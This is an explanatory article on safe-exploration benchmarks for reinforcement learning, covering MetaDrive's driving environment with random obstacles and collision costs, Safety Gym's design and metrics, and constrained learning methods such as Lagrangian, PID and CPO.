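# Safe exploration benchmarks for autonomous driving: random obstacles, collisions that do not end the episode, and cost signals

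## Safe exploration and the constrained learning problem

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping harm low while a machine is still learning by trial and error. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical score for them and gradually shifts towards those that score well. Several simulated test suites for the problem involve driving, and the best known is part of the simulator MetaDrive. Its car drives along generated roads with randomly placed cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles. When the car hits one of them, the simulator adds the collision to a separate count, called the cost, and the run continues. Researchers judge a learning method by both the car's progress and the cost it accumulates.

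### How a simulated car learns

In *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives an observation at every time step. The observation contains 240 distance readings, like those from a laser scanner, reaching 50 metres around the car. It also includes the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the edges of the road, and the positions of the next checkpoints on the route. The agent responds with an action, which sets the steering, accelerator and brake. The agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network, and learning means adjusting that network.

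After each step, the simulator returns a reward, which the agent is trained to maximize. Most of the reward is for progress, measured as the distance the car has moved along its lane since the previous step. A smaller part grows with speed and reaches 0.1 per step at 80 km/h. On the last step, the reward is instead +10 if the car has reached its destination, or −5 if it has crashed or left the drivable area.

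An episode is one run, from reset to end. It terminates when an event such as arrival or a crash ends it, and it is truncated when it reaches the time limit, which is 1,500 steps in these experiments. In the safe-exploration version of the task, hitting a vehicle or an obstacle does not terminate the episode, which changes what an agent can learn from a crash.

An agent that learns to drive by trial and error starts out steering more or less at random, and it learns to avoid barriers by hitting them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a general test suite for safe exploration, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails about at the start of training and may hit people working nearby. The danger is more obvious with a car, and Li and colleagues name public safety as the reason driving research relies on simulators, where a crash uses up only a little computing time.

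Ray, Achiam and Amodei give a reason to count crashes even in simulation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. They expected that some settings, especially those in which AI systems interact with people, would be too hard to simulate well, and that developers would start to train agents directly in the real world. A simulated crash therefore stands in for a real one, and a method that learns to drive with few of them is a candidate for learning on a real vehicle. The argument depends on that forecast, because a developer who trains a policy entirely in simulation and freezes it before installing it in a car has little reason to care how often it crashed during training, as long as the finished policy drives safely.

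Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering danger to learn about it. For these methods, the realistic goal is fewer crashes during learning, not the car OpenAI hoped for, which would learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

### A limit on cost

Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constraints, and their formulation is still in use. Its formal name is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task like the car's: the possible states, the actions, the probability of passing from one state to another, and the reward for doing so. The constrained version adds a cost at every step and a limit, d, on the total. In the form that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, apply to driving,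 the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is the policy, τ is everything that happens in one episode under that policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over many episodes. The task is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost per episode is at most d. Cost is usually 1 for a step in collision and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 1 permits one collision step per episode on average. A car that never moves will normally satisfy any limit, so a cost figure means little without the reward or the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the vehicle reaches its destination.

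Keeping cost separate from reward is practical because a designer can more easily set a tolerable number of collisions than decide how many metres of progress should offset one collision. A standing objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a danger, the constraint will not cover it. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that people can learn or write cost functions with the same tools they use for rewards. They also conjecture that a prohibition such as "do not physically strike a human" should carry over from task to task better than a reward does.

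The CMDP, as the driving suites use it, constrains the mean cost over episodes, so individual episodes can far exceed the limit. A car that completes 99 episodes without contact and spends 100 steps scraping along a barrier in the next one satisfies a limit of 1. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that for a wheeled robot in Safety Gym, one constrained algorithm had a mean cost of 16.75 during training, while the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 53 or more. Researchers can instead constrain the probability of a bad episode or the average cost over the worst ones.

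The cost signal also gives no warning of a collision because, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, it becomes nonzero only when the collision happens. A car closing on a barrier receives the same zero cost as a car on an open road. The agent can learn to predict cost from earlier states, but it needs collisions to learn from.

### From a limit to a penalty

Two general-purpose learning algorithms appear repeatedly in the driving results. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each policy update and learns only from episodes just driven with the current policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so it usually needs less driving. It also encourages some randomness in the choice of action. Neither algorithm includes a cost limit in its basic form.

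The simplest addition is reward shaping, which subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate chosen in advance. This rate is hard to choose. Suppose a hasty policy covers 300 metres before time runs out and spends 5 steps in collision, while a careful one covers 250 metres and hits nothing. At one point per metre and a penalty of 1 per collision step, the hasty policy wins by 295 to 250. A penalty of 20 lowers its score to 200, so the careful policy wins. But a policy early in training might cover only 30 metres with 3 collision steps. At a penalty of 20 it scores −30, while standing still scores 0, so the same penalty teaches it not to move.

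*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in one experiment. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred massive cost, while a penalty of 5 kept it from ever learning to earn reward. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints in deep learning generally, but acknowledges that fixed penalties fit ordinary training software and are often a serviceable baseline.

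OpenAI describes the alternative through a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate and then adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The Lagrangian method automates this. It trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where the multiplier λ is the fine, and it updates λ after each batch of episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{C} - d)\big).$$

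In this rule, C̄ is the mean cost per episode in the latest batch and α is the step size. Li and colleagues set the limit at 1 and the step size at 0.01. In testing, they measured a mean episode cost of 3.38 for an agent with reward shaping. A batch with that mean would exceed the limit by 2.38, so the multiplier would rise by 0.01 × 2.38 = 0.0238. If the multiplier started at zero, the penalty for a step in collision would then equal the reward for about two centimetres of progress. A hundred such updates would bring the multiplier to 2.38. If the mean cost then dropped to 0.5, the multiplier would fall by 0.005 per update. Tetteh and Fleming's software passes the excess through a more elaborate optimiser, so its steps differ in size.

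Early in training, the agent therefore faces almost no penalty for crashing, which keeps it from learning to stay parked but also does little to discourage collisions. The delay also makes cost oscillate, a problem that *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) analyses in terms of control engineering. Because the multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, it keeps rising while cost exceeds the limit and peaks just as cost comes back down. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and cost rises past the limit again. Stooke et al. observed either this oscillation or a slow recovery from overshoot in a majority of Safety Gym environments. Larger step sizes for the multiplier shortened the oscillations, but at high values the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agents received less reward.

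Their remedy uses a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a standard device in engineering. It adds two terms to the running sum, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds when cost is rising. In one of their experiments, the proportional weight was 1 and the weight on the running sum was 0.01. With the excess of 2.38, the proportional term alone would immediately raise the multiplier by 2.38, a hundred times the plain update, and would fall to zero as soon as cost returned to the limit. The derivative term can act even before cost reaches the limit. In Safety Gym, the proportional term damped the oscillations while reward stayed fairly high.

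It is less clear whether the gain is general. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian training on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. Researchers are still revising the update rule. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents both versions as special cases of another controller, and Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) propose another rule in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the MetaDrive results, Li and colleagues used the PID version only with SAC.

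Lagrangian methods are only guaranteed to satisfy the cost limit once training has converged. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, aims to satisfy it during training as well. CPO restricts each update to a small region around the current policy, where simple approximations of reward and cost remain usable. Within that region, it looks for the step that increases reward the most while keeping estimated cost under the limit, and it recomputes the multiplier at each update. If the proposed step exceeds the estimated limit, CPO shortens it. If no step in the region can satisfy the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

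A theorem bounds how far the next policy's cost can exceed d, and from this comes CPO's reputation for near-satisfaction of constraints throughout training. The guarantee is looser than it sounds. The bound on the excess is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the size of the permitted step, γ is the discount factor (the rate at which later steps count for less), and ε is the most by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any one state. With the values in the MetaDrive experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it comes to about 1,400 times ε. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update that the theorem covers.

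The evidence therefore has to come from experiments, and these disagree on whether CPO or Lagrangian methods keep closer to the cost limit. In the 2017 tests, CPO held cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method overshot and undershot it. In Safety Gym two years later, the Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more or less reliably and CPO mostly did not. The results of the *GUARD* benchmark (2023) agree with Safety Gym's. Lagrangian methods were the safest, and CPO and its relatives earned more reward at the expense of safety. According to Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Safety Gym exposed CPO's weaknesses and so prompted the work on PID control.

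### Which policy has to be safe, and where

A training run produces a series of policies, and the CMDP formula does not specify which of them must respect the limit. If only the last one must, the aim is a safe final policy. Stooke and colleagues apply the constraint to every policy from the start of training, which is safe exploration in the proper sense. Two agents may both finish with a mean cost of 1 per episode even though one of them averaged 50 over its first thousand episodes. Testing only the final policy would miss those 50,000 collision steps. Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

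An experiment in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) illustrates the same point with real agents. A robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed hazards. CPO and two Lagrangian methods took unsafe actions while improving their policies, whereas the paper's own method took none. However, that method worked on a simplified version of the problem, with the arena divided into a 50 by 50 grid, and a road with moving traffic would be much harder to divide this way.

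An agent can keep its cost low during training and still collide often on a map it has never seen. Li and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of maps. Agents trained on few maps had a high cost on new ones even where their training cost was low, and more varied training helped. No rule for updating the multiplier can fix this problem by itself, because the updates depend only on episodes the agent has already driven. Benchmark designers add variety by randomising the layout of roads, obstacles or hazards, so that the agent cannot rely on memorising one scene.

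## Safety Gym, the general suite of 2019

Safety Gym has no roads or traffic, but the driving suites adopted most of its design. It places things to avoid at random, separates cost from reward, and lets an episode continue after a mistake. OpenAI released it in November 2019 as a tool for building environments, along with a ready-made set that runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each of these, a robot performs a task on a cluttered floor. Ray and colleagues made 18 environments with costs for testing constrained methods, and nine without, so that researchers can check that an algorithm learns the task before they add anything to avoid.

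OpenAI expected developers to eventually measure the safety of their systems much as they measure accuracy, and thought governments might use those measurements to set standards. How useful the measurements are depends on what the suite counts as unsafe.

### Robots, tasks and unsafe elements

The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for going forwards or backwards. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it must learn to coordinate all twelve before it can do anything useful. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo's body so that random movements should keep it upright and carry it some distance.

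The robot called Car has two parallel wheels, each with its own motor, and a free-rolling rear wheel. It turns by running the two driven wheels at different speeds. Ray and colleagues compare it to the simple robots that schools use for teaching. We can learn little about driving from results for Car, because the robot may cross the floor in any direction and has no lane to keep, route to follow or other vehicles to give way to.

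Safety Gym's sensors also make the problem easier. The robot gets a separate ring of distance readings for each kind of object, so the readings distinguish a goal from a pillar. By default, the suite's main source file, *engine.py*, calculates these readings from the objects' positions instead of tracing rays through the scene, so a pillar does not hide the objects behind it.

Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal, it must reach a marked circle, and the software then places a new circle somewhere else. In Button, it must touch the one lit button among several, and the software then picks a new target. In Push, it must move a box into a marked circle. The ready-made environments give a reward at every step for getting closer to the target and a bonus for reaching it. Under the default settings in the source file, a robot in Goal earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the circle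 and one more when it arrives.

Safety Gym has five kinds of unsafe element. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter, but it incurs cost while inside one. Vases are light blocks that the robot must not touch or move. Pillars are rigid and fixed in place, and gremlins move by themselves. The buttons in the Button task are also unsafe elements, since pressing a wrong one incurs cost. Ray and colleagues chose elements that behave differently so that an agent cannot treat them all alike. A vase moves when hit, a pillar blocks the path, and a gremlin can run into a robot that is standing still.

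The density of these elements sets the level of difficulty, and level 0 has none. According to the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor that maintains these tasks, the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase at level 1, and ten of each at level 2. Hitting the vase at level 1 adds no cost, so all the cost in that environment comes from time spent inside the hazards, which are marked circles. Push similarly has one cost-free pillar at level 1 and several pillars that add cost at level 2. Button has gremlins and wrong buttons at both levels. Three robots, three tasks and the two upper levels make up the 18 environments with costs.

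An agent that ignores the cost signal can earn more reward by driving straight through a hazard than by going around it. The reward for approaching a goal depends only on how much closer the robot gets, so both routes earn the same amount, but the detour takes more steps and leaves fewer for the next goal. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained algorithms among their baselines partly to check that reward and safety did conflict, and those agents scored highly by behaving unsafely.

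### A new layout for every episode

Ray and colleagues worried that earlier reinforcement learning benchmarks required little generalisation, so an agent could succeed by memorising a trajectory. Safety Gym therefore rearranges the objects on the floor at the start of every episode. The code in *engine.py* places the objects one at a time, drawing a random position for each and rejecting any position too close to an object already placed. If 100 draws fail for one object, the code discards the layout and starts again.

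The code assigns each kind of object a radius that determines how close to it other objects can start. By default this radius is 0.4 metres for both the robot and a hazard, so their centres start at least 0.8 metres apart. The hazard itself has a default radius of 0.3 metres, so the robot's centre starts at least 0.5 metres outside it. The code then checks that the starting cost is zero and stops with an error if it is not, so any cost in an episode comes from what happens after the start.

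Because the positions vary continuously, an agent will almost never see the same layout twice. The cost during training in Safety Gym therefore already reflects unfamiliar layouts, although they all come from one distribution, with the same kinds and numbers of objects. In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, agents could train on a handful of maps and then do badly on new ones. Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate test layouts, but the building tool lets other researchers do so.

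### The cost signal and the fixed episode

After each step, the environment returns the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary called info. Ray and colleagues put the cost in info, which holds extra details that ordinary learning algorithms ignore. It has an entry for each kind of unsafe element that carries a cost and another, named "cost", for all of them together. An algorithm not designed for safety can therefore run in Safety Gym unchanged while the researcher counts what the agent hits. MetaDrive also returns its cost in info, as its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* explains.

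In the ready-made environments, the combined cost of a step is either 0 or 1. According to the documentation of ALF, a software library that can load the suite, any positive cost becomes 1. A robot therefore incurs the same cost per step whether it brushes against one vase or stands in a hazard while touching two, and whether it grazes a pillar or rams it.

The total cost is the number of unsafe steps, which can be much larger than the number of accidents. A robot that spends 40 steps inside a hazard receives a cost of 40. The default settings also add cost while a vase is moving, so one hard knock can add cost after the robot has moved away.

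Aray, one of Safety Gym's developers, doubted in a comment on the forum LessWrong that such a sharp division will last. Aray expects a smooth range between things people want and things they do not, and gives the example of a robot arm. Crashing into the table is plainly an accident, but some motions merely wear the arm out faster than others, and its owner would like to avoid those too. The suite's building tool allows graded costs, but the published baselines do not use them.

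Every episode in the experiments lasts 1,000 steps. Reaching a goal brings a new goal and touching a pillar incurs a cost, but neither ends the episode. In the terms used for driving, Safety Gym truncates episodes rather than terminating them, except for technical reasons such as finding no free spot for a new goal. An agent that enters a hazard at step 50 still has 950 steps left to earn reward or incur more cost.

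### Return, episode cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues track three quantities throughout training. The return is the average total reward per episode, and the episode cost is the average total cost per episode, to which the limit d applies. The cost rate, written ρ below, is the average cost per step over all training so far. Return and episode cost measure the agent's current behavior, while early mistakes still count toward the cost rate even after the agent has become perfectly safe.

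The fixed episode length gives the cost rate a natural target. If every episode lasts T steps, the average cost per episode over the whole run is ρT. Requiring this average to stay within the limit means ρT ≤ d. With the values that Ray and colleagues used, d = 25 and T = 1,000, the target is

$$\rho\le\frac{25}{1000}=0.025,$$

or one unsafe step in every forty. Where arrival ends the episode, as it does in MetaDrive, T varies from one episode to the next and the conversion needs the average length.

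The target is lenient. A run of 10 million steps can include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet it, and a run of 100 million, the length Ray and colleagues used for Doggo, can include 2.5 million. Aray repeats a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times, which is about right for Doggo.

There was no agreed measure of safety during training when Ray and colleagues wrote. Some researchers compared learning curves and preferred the method that seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes in cost, while others counted how often an agent entered a bad state. Ray and colleagues chose to count, and divided the count by the number of steps to get a cost rate, which they acknowledged was "potentially controversial". Their main argument was that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The division also makes runs of different lengths easier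 to compare. They included every unsafe step, not only those over the limit, because they reasoned that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk.

They also admit that cost rate can mislead. One agent might have a cost of 25 in every episode, while another swings between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, though the second is clearly less desirable. A long run can also hide a bad start. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 over its first 1,000 episodes and 10 after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 after 2,000 episodes and 0.019 after 10,000, so whether it meets the target depends on when the researcher stops. A plot of episode cost over time shows the first problem, and the second is a reason to compare only runs of similar length.

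Ray and colleagues rank every agent that ends training within the cost limit above every agent that ends over it. Of two agents within the limit, one ranks higher only if it has a better return or cost rate and is no worse on the other. Taken literally, the rule ranks a robot that never moves above one that earns a high return but ends training with an episode cost of 26. It also leaves many pairs unranked, such as an agent with a higher return and one with a lower cost rate over training.

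### What the first algorithms scored

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) without any information about cost, the same two with a Lagrangian multiplier, and CPO. TRPO is an older method that limits how far each update may move the policy, and CPO is based on it. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. For Point and Car, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so a run had about 333 updates.

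The scale of reward and cost differs between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved in the same environment. For the violation, they divided the agent's cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit. With a limit of 25, if PPO ended with an episode cost of 150 and an agent ended with 50, the agent's violation was 25/125 = 0.2. An agent within the limit scores 0. The averages over all 18 environments were as follows.

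| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods finished close to the cost limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO earned more than three quarters of PPO's return, but its final policies still had 59% of PPO's excess cost. CPO comes below both Lagrangian methods under the ranking rule. Neither Lagrangian method outranks the other, because the TRPO version earned a higher return and the PPO version had a slightly lower cost rate.

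These cost rates are relative to PPO's, so they do not show whether a run met the target of 0.025. A relative rate of 0.245 would correspond to 0.0245, just under the target, where PPO's own rate was 0.1, but to 0.049, almost double the target, where PPO's rate was 0.2.

PPO-Lagrangian's return and cost rate fell by nearly the same proportion, so it is unclear whether the robots learned to steer around hazards or just did about a quarter as much of everything. The results for separate robots help distinguish the two. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 of PPO's return at 0.274 of its cost rate, which suggests that it did learn to avoid hazards. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. Doggo learned to walk well when trained without regard to cost, so these methods failed specifically at combining walking with safety. CPO did get Doggo moving, with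 a return of 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which had no information about cost.

A more crowded floor also reduced return sharply. Between level 1 and level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's relative return dropped from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153.

CPO's poor results contradicted the 2017 tests, in which it had kept close to its limit. Ray and colleagues attributed this to errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that their environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of failure that the 2017 version had used to adjust the cost signal. They tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and warned against treating the results as the best that any of them could do. With three seeds per environment, the small gap between the two Lagrangian methods is weak evidence that one is better, but the gap between them and CPO is too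 large to dismiss because of the few seeds.

### The limit of 25 and its critics

Safety Gym sets no cost limit, which Ray and colleagues leave to the system's designer. They chose a limit of 25 for their experiments, and later researchers often kept it. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to this practice in *SB-TRPO*. They think a positive limit makes sense for costs such as battery use or wear. But they argue that when any cost represents a catastrophe, no amount is acceptable, and the limit becomes one more setting to tune.

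Ray and colleagues had defended cost limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer. The disagreement depends on what a unit of cost represents, and experiments in Safety Gym cannot settle it because the hazards are circles on a floor that don't represent any particular danger.

Wagner and colleagues reran ten existing methods and tested a new one of their own on level-2 tasks in the successor suite, with a cost limit of zero. They ran each method with five seeds, for 20 million steps per run. They also reported the share of episodes with no unsafe steps, which can't be seen from the average cost. For the Car robot in the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 2.6, but only 45% of its episodes were free of cost. TRPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 0.29 with 75% of episodes free of cost, and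 CPO had a reward of −0.89 with 82%. A negative reward in this task means the robot moved away from its goals on balance. The safest method, a variant of CPO, had a reward of −2.1 with 89% of episodes free of cost.

Their own method requires each update to achieve only part of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments, and leaves the rest of the step for improving reward. It reached a reward of 2.1 with 66% of episodes free of cost. That is a better compromise than most, but the robot still entered a hazard or hit a vase in a third of its episodes, which is hardly safe. Six years after Safety Gym's release, no method in the comparison came near perfect safety on the harder tasks.

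A cost limit of zero is a particular problem for Lagrangian methods, because the multiplier falls only when mean cost is below the limit, and cost cannot be negative. Every unsafe episode therefore raises the penalty permanently, and an agent that crashes often early in training may never start moving again. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15, the existing methods became less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward, and on the harder tasks they gained a modest amount of reward but became clearly less safe. All these figures describe the policy at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator and leave safe exploration out of their scope, so the comparison does not show which method did the least harm while learning.

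### Learning about danger with less of it

All five of the original baselines learn from a batch of fresh episodes and then discard it. Without a replay buffer (a store of past experience), they must keep encountering danger to learn about it. Once a policy has become careful, its new batches contain few examples of what it is avoiding. These methods therefore can't reduce their cost rate below a certain level, however well the multiplier works. Ray and colleagues were especially interested in two ways around this limit: methods that remember past experience, and methods that learn a model of the environment and can try out dangerous actions inside it.

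Other researchers have used Safety Gym to test planning with a learned model. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) compared this approach with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the Goal task. The comparison includes total cost during training as well as cost per episode, in keeping with Safety Gym's purpose.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related method, MASE, which estimates the safety cost with a statistical model. On the level-1 Goal task with Point and Car, MASE stayed within the cost limit of 20, while the methods it was compared with exceeded it in most episodes. This result is much closer to safe exploration than a low cost at the end of training. But these environments, in which only hazards add to the cost, are among the easiest in the suite.

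### Whether constraints help with a badly specified objective

Another objection is that constraints only move the problem of misspecified objectives from the reward to the cost function. This would be true even if an algorithm satisfied its constraints perfectly. Much research on AI safety concerns this problem, in which an objective looks right but is wrong, and an agent does harm by pursuing exactly what its designer wrote down.

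In Safety Gym's level-1 Goal task, the robot can knock over the vase in every episode and still finish with a cost of zero, because the designers deliberately left the vase out of the cost function. In a real system, someone might leave something out by accident, and no value of the cost limit would reveal the mistake.

Critics of hand-written objectives often prefer to derive them from human data, for instance by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Ray and colleagues would derive cost functions the same way, and they conjecture that keeping reward and cost separate would make the learning easier. Separating what to do from what not to do gives the algorithm information about the problem's structure, and algorithms that can use such structure generally need less data. Ray and colleagues also expect prohibitions to transfer between tasks better than rewards, because a reward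 function learned for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, while a ban on hitting people applies to both.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether constraints have much to do with exploration. In the LessWrong discussion that Aray contributed to, Hubinger treated constraints as part of the objective, written in a slightly different form. On this view, constrained training is mainly a way to specify what people want, though Hubinger granted that it is relevant to exploration to the extent that it restricts what the agent tries during training. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had pointed out in an earlier exchange with Hubinger that Safety Gym measures violations throughout training, which is clearly a measure of exploration.

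Both have a point, because the suite combines two independent proposals. A researcher could report the cost rate of an agent trained on a single reward with a fixed penalty, or could impose a cost limit on the final policy alone and ignore the costs incurred during training. The limit does help with one kind of bad specification, a penalty of the wrong size, as the 2017 experiment with the running robot showed.

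Ray and colleagues suggest experiments that could begin to test the conjecture that prohibitions carry over. One could train an agent at level 1 and move it to level 2, where the task is the same but the safety requirements are stricter, or keep the requirements and change the task. In the second case, the agent may lose its cautious behavior while it learns the new task. They also recommend using the suite to study costs learned from people. Their baselines all use hand-written costs and train each agent on a single environment, so they provide no evidence for or against the conjecture.

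## MetaDrive's safe-exploration environment: roads, obstacles and collision costs

MetaDrive applies much of Safety Gym's design to a road. Lanes, traffic and obstacles replace circles on a floor, and the car has a route to follow. In Li and colleagues' design, four software components called managers build each scene. The map manager sets the road network, the traffic manager adds other vehicles, the object manager scatters obstacles, and the agent manager places the agent's car. Researchers can add or replace managers separately. The safe-exploration environment is roughly the ordinary driving environment with added obstacles and different rules for crashes.

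### Building a road from blocks

A MetaDrive map is a chain or network of road sections called blocks. Block types include straight roads, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-intersections and four-way intersections. Each block is a small graph whose edges are lanes and whose nodes are the points where lanes join. Blocks also have sockets, which are short stretches of road where another block can attach, and spawn points, where vehicles can start. A roundabout has four sockets and a T-intersection has three. Each block type has its own permitted ranges for properties such as lane count, lane width and road curvature.

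Li and colleagues call their algorithm Block Incremental Generation. It builds a map with a chosen number of blocks as follows:

1. Pick a block type at random, with every type equally likely, and draw its properties from the permitted ranges.
2. Pick a socket on the new block and a socket on the existing network, and rotate the new block until the two fit together.
3. Check whether any lane of the new block crosses a lane already on the map. If none does, attach the block and return to step 1 for the next one.
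4. If there is a crossing, discard the block and try another, up to a maximum of T attempts.
5. If all T attempts fail, remove the block attached most recently and try something else in its place.

The algorithm escapes dead ends by backtracking, which means removing a block that had already passed the check. For example, if four curves bend so far round that the open end of the road faces the side of the first curve, any fifth block would cross the existing road. After T failures, the algorithm removes the fourth curve and tries another block in its place. If it runs out of attempts for the first block, it starts again with an empty map.

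All block types are equally likely, so a roundabout comes up as often as a straight road. This gives the agent more practice at merging and turning than it would get on an ordinary journey. Researchers can also fix the order of the blocks and randomize only their shapes. They specify the order with a string of letters, in which C stands for a curve, X for an intersection and O for a roundabout.

The *Environments* page of MetaDrive's current documentation shows three-block and five-block maps generated from the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws. The smaller map is often part of the larger one or has a similar structure. A researcher who trains on three-block maps and tests on five-block maps should therefore use different seeds for the test maps, or the agent will be tested on some familiar stretches of road.

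### Traffic that waits for the car

In trigger mode, the default traffic mode, the other vehicles stand still until the agent's car comes near. At an intersection, for example, they set off when the car drives in. The software removes them once they reach their destinations. Li and colleagues designed this mode to maximize interaction between the agent and the traffic. If every vehicle set off at the start of the episode, many could have left an intersection before the agent reached it.

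The main alternative is respawn mode, in which vehicles start driving immediately and return to a spawn point after finishing their trips. This keeps traffic density steady. A hybrid mode combines the two, and a basic mode has neither waiting nor respawning.

A rule-based driver controls each of these vehicles. It uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, and has further rules for lane changes and emergency stops. The traffic responds to the agent's car, so a driver behind it can brake if it stops suddenly. This prevents some collisions that a careless agent would otherwise cause, and the cost signal does not record these near misses. It also does not record fault, so the agent incurs the same cost whether it hits another vehicle or is hit by one.

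The setting traffic_density controls the number of vehicles. MetaDrive's documentation gives an example with ten maps, which averaged 8.0 vehicles at the default density of 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5. *Environment Configuration*, from the documentation for MetaDrive's predecessor PGDrive, defines the setting as the number of vehicles per 10 metres, so 0.1 would mean one vehicle every 100 metres. According to the current documentation, the setting has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles, although in its example five times the density produced about 5.4 times as many.

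### Cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles

The object manager scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles along the road. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, the broken-down vehicles have warning triangles. Only some obstacles can move when hit. The obstacles force the car to change lanes often and brake hard while also dealing with traffic.

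The setting accident_prob, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how many obstacles there are. On a map of five curves, MetaDrive's documentation counts 12 objects at a setting of 0.1 and 27 at 1.0, so a tenfold increase in the setting only a little more than doubled the number of objects. Other maps may give different counts. Because the setting alone is a poor guide to how crowded a road is, comparing two experiments requires the number of obstacles and the length of the road.

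Reward and safety also conflict differently in MetaDrive than in Safety Gym. MetaDrive's obstacles are solid bodies in a physics simulation, unlike Safety Gym's hazard circles. A car that hits a barrier will usually lose speed and may get stuck, so it loses reward even without a collision penalty. A cone is easier to push aside. The agent gains most from risking a collision when the obstacle is light or when avoiding it means braking behind slow traffic.

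### What the agent can detect

The standard observation is a list of 259 numbers, according to MetaDrive's *Observation*. Of these, 240 are the distance readings, and the other 19 describe the state of the car and its route. The software scales each distance reading to between 0 and 1, so with a range of 50 metres, a reading of 0.2 means the nearest obstacle in that direction is 10 metres away. The agent also receives the direction and curvature of the road. The checkpoints on the route are about 50 metres apart.

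MetaDrive's distance readings are less informative than Safety Gym's, which use a separate ring for each kind of object. Each MetaDrive beam returns only the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a truck can hide a cone, and a single reading does not distinguish the two. One scan also does not show whether the vehicle ahead is moving or has broken down. Researchers can optionally add the positions and headings of detected vehicles to the observation.

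The spacing of the beams limits how early the agent can detect small obstacles. If 240 beams are evenly spaced around the car, they are 1.5 degrees apart. At 50 metres the gaps are 1.3 metres wide, and a cone can easily fall between two beams. A beam may hit a cone 40 centimetres wide from farther away by chance, but is certain to hit it only within about 15 metres. At 80 km/h, the car covers 15 metres in 0.7 seconds, which leaves some time to steer but not enough distance for an ordinary car to stop.

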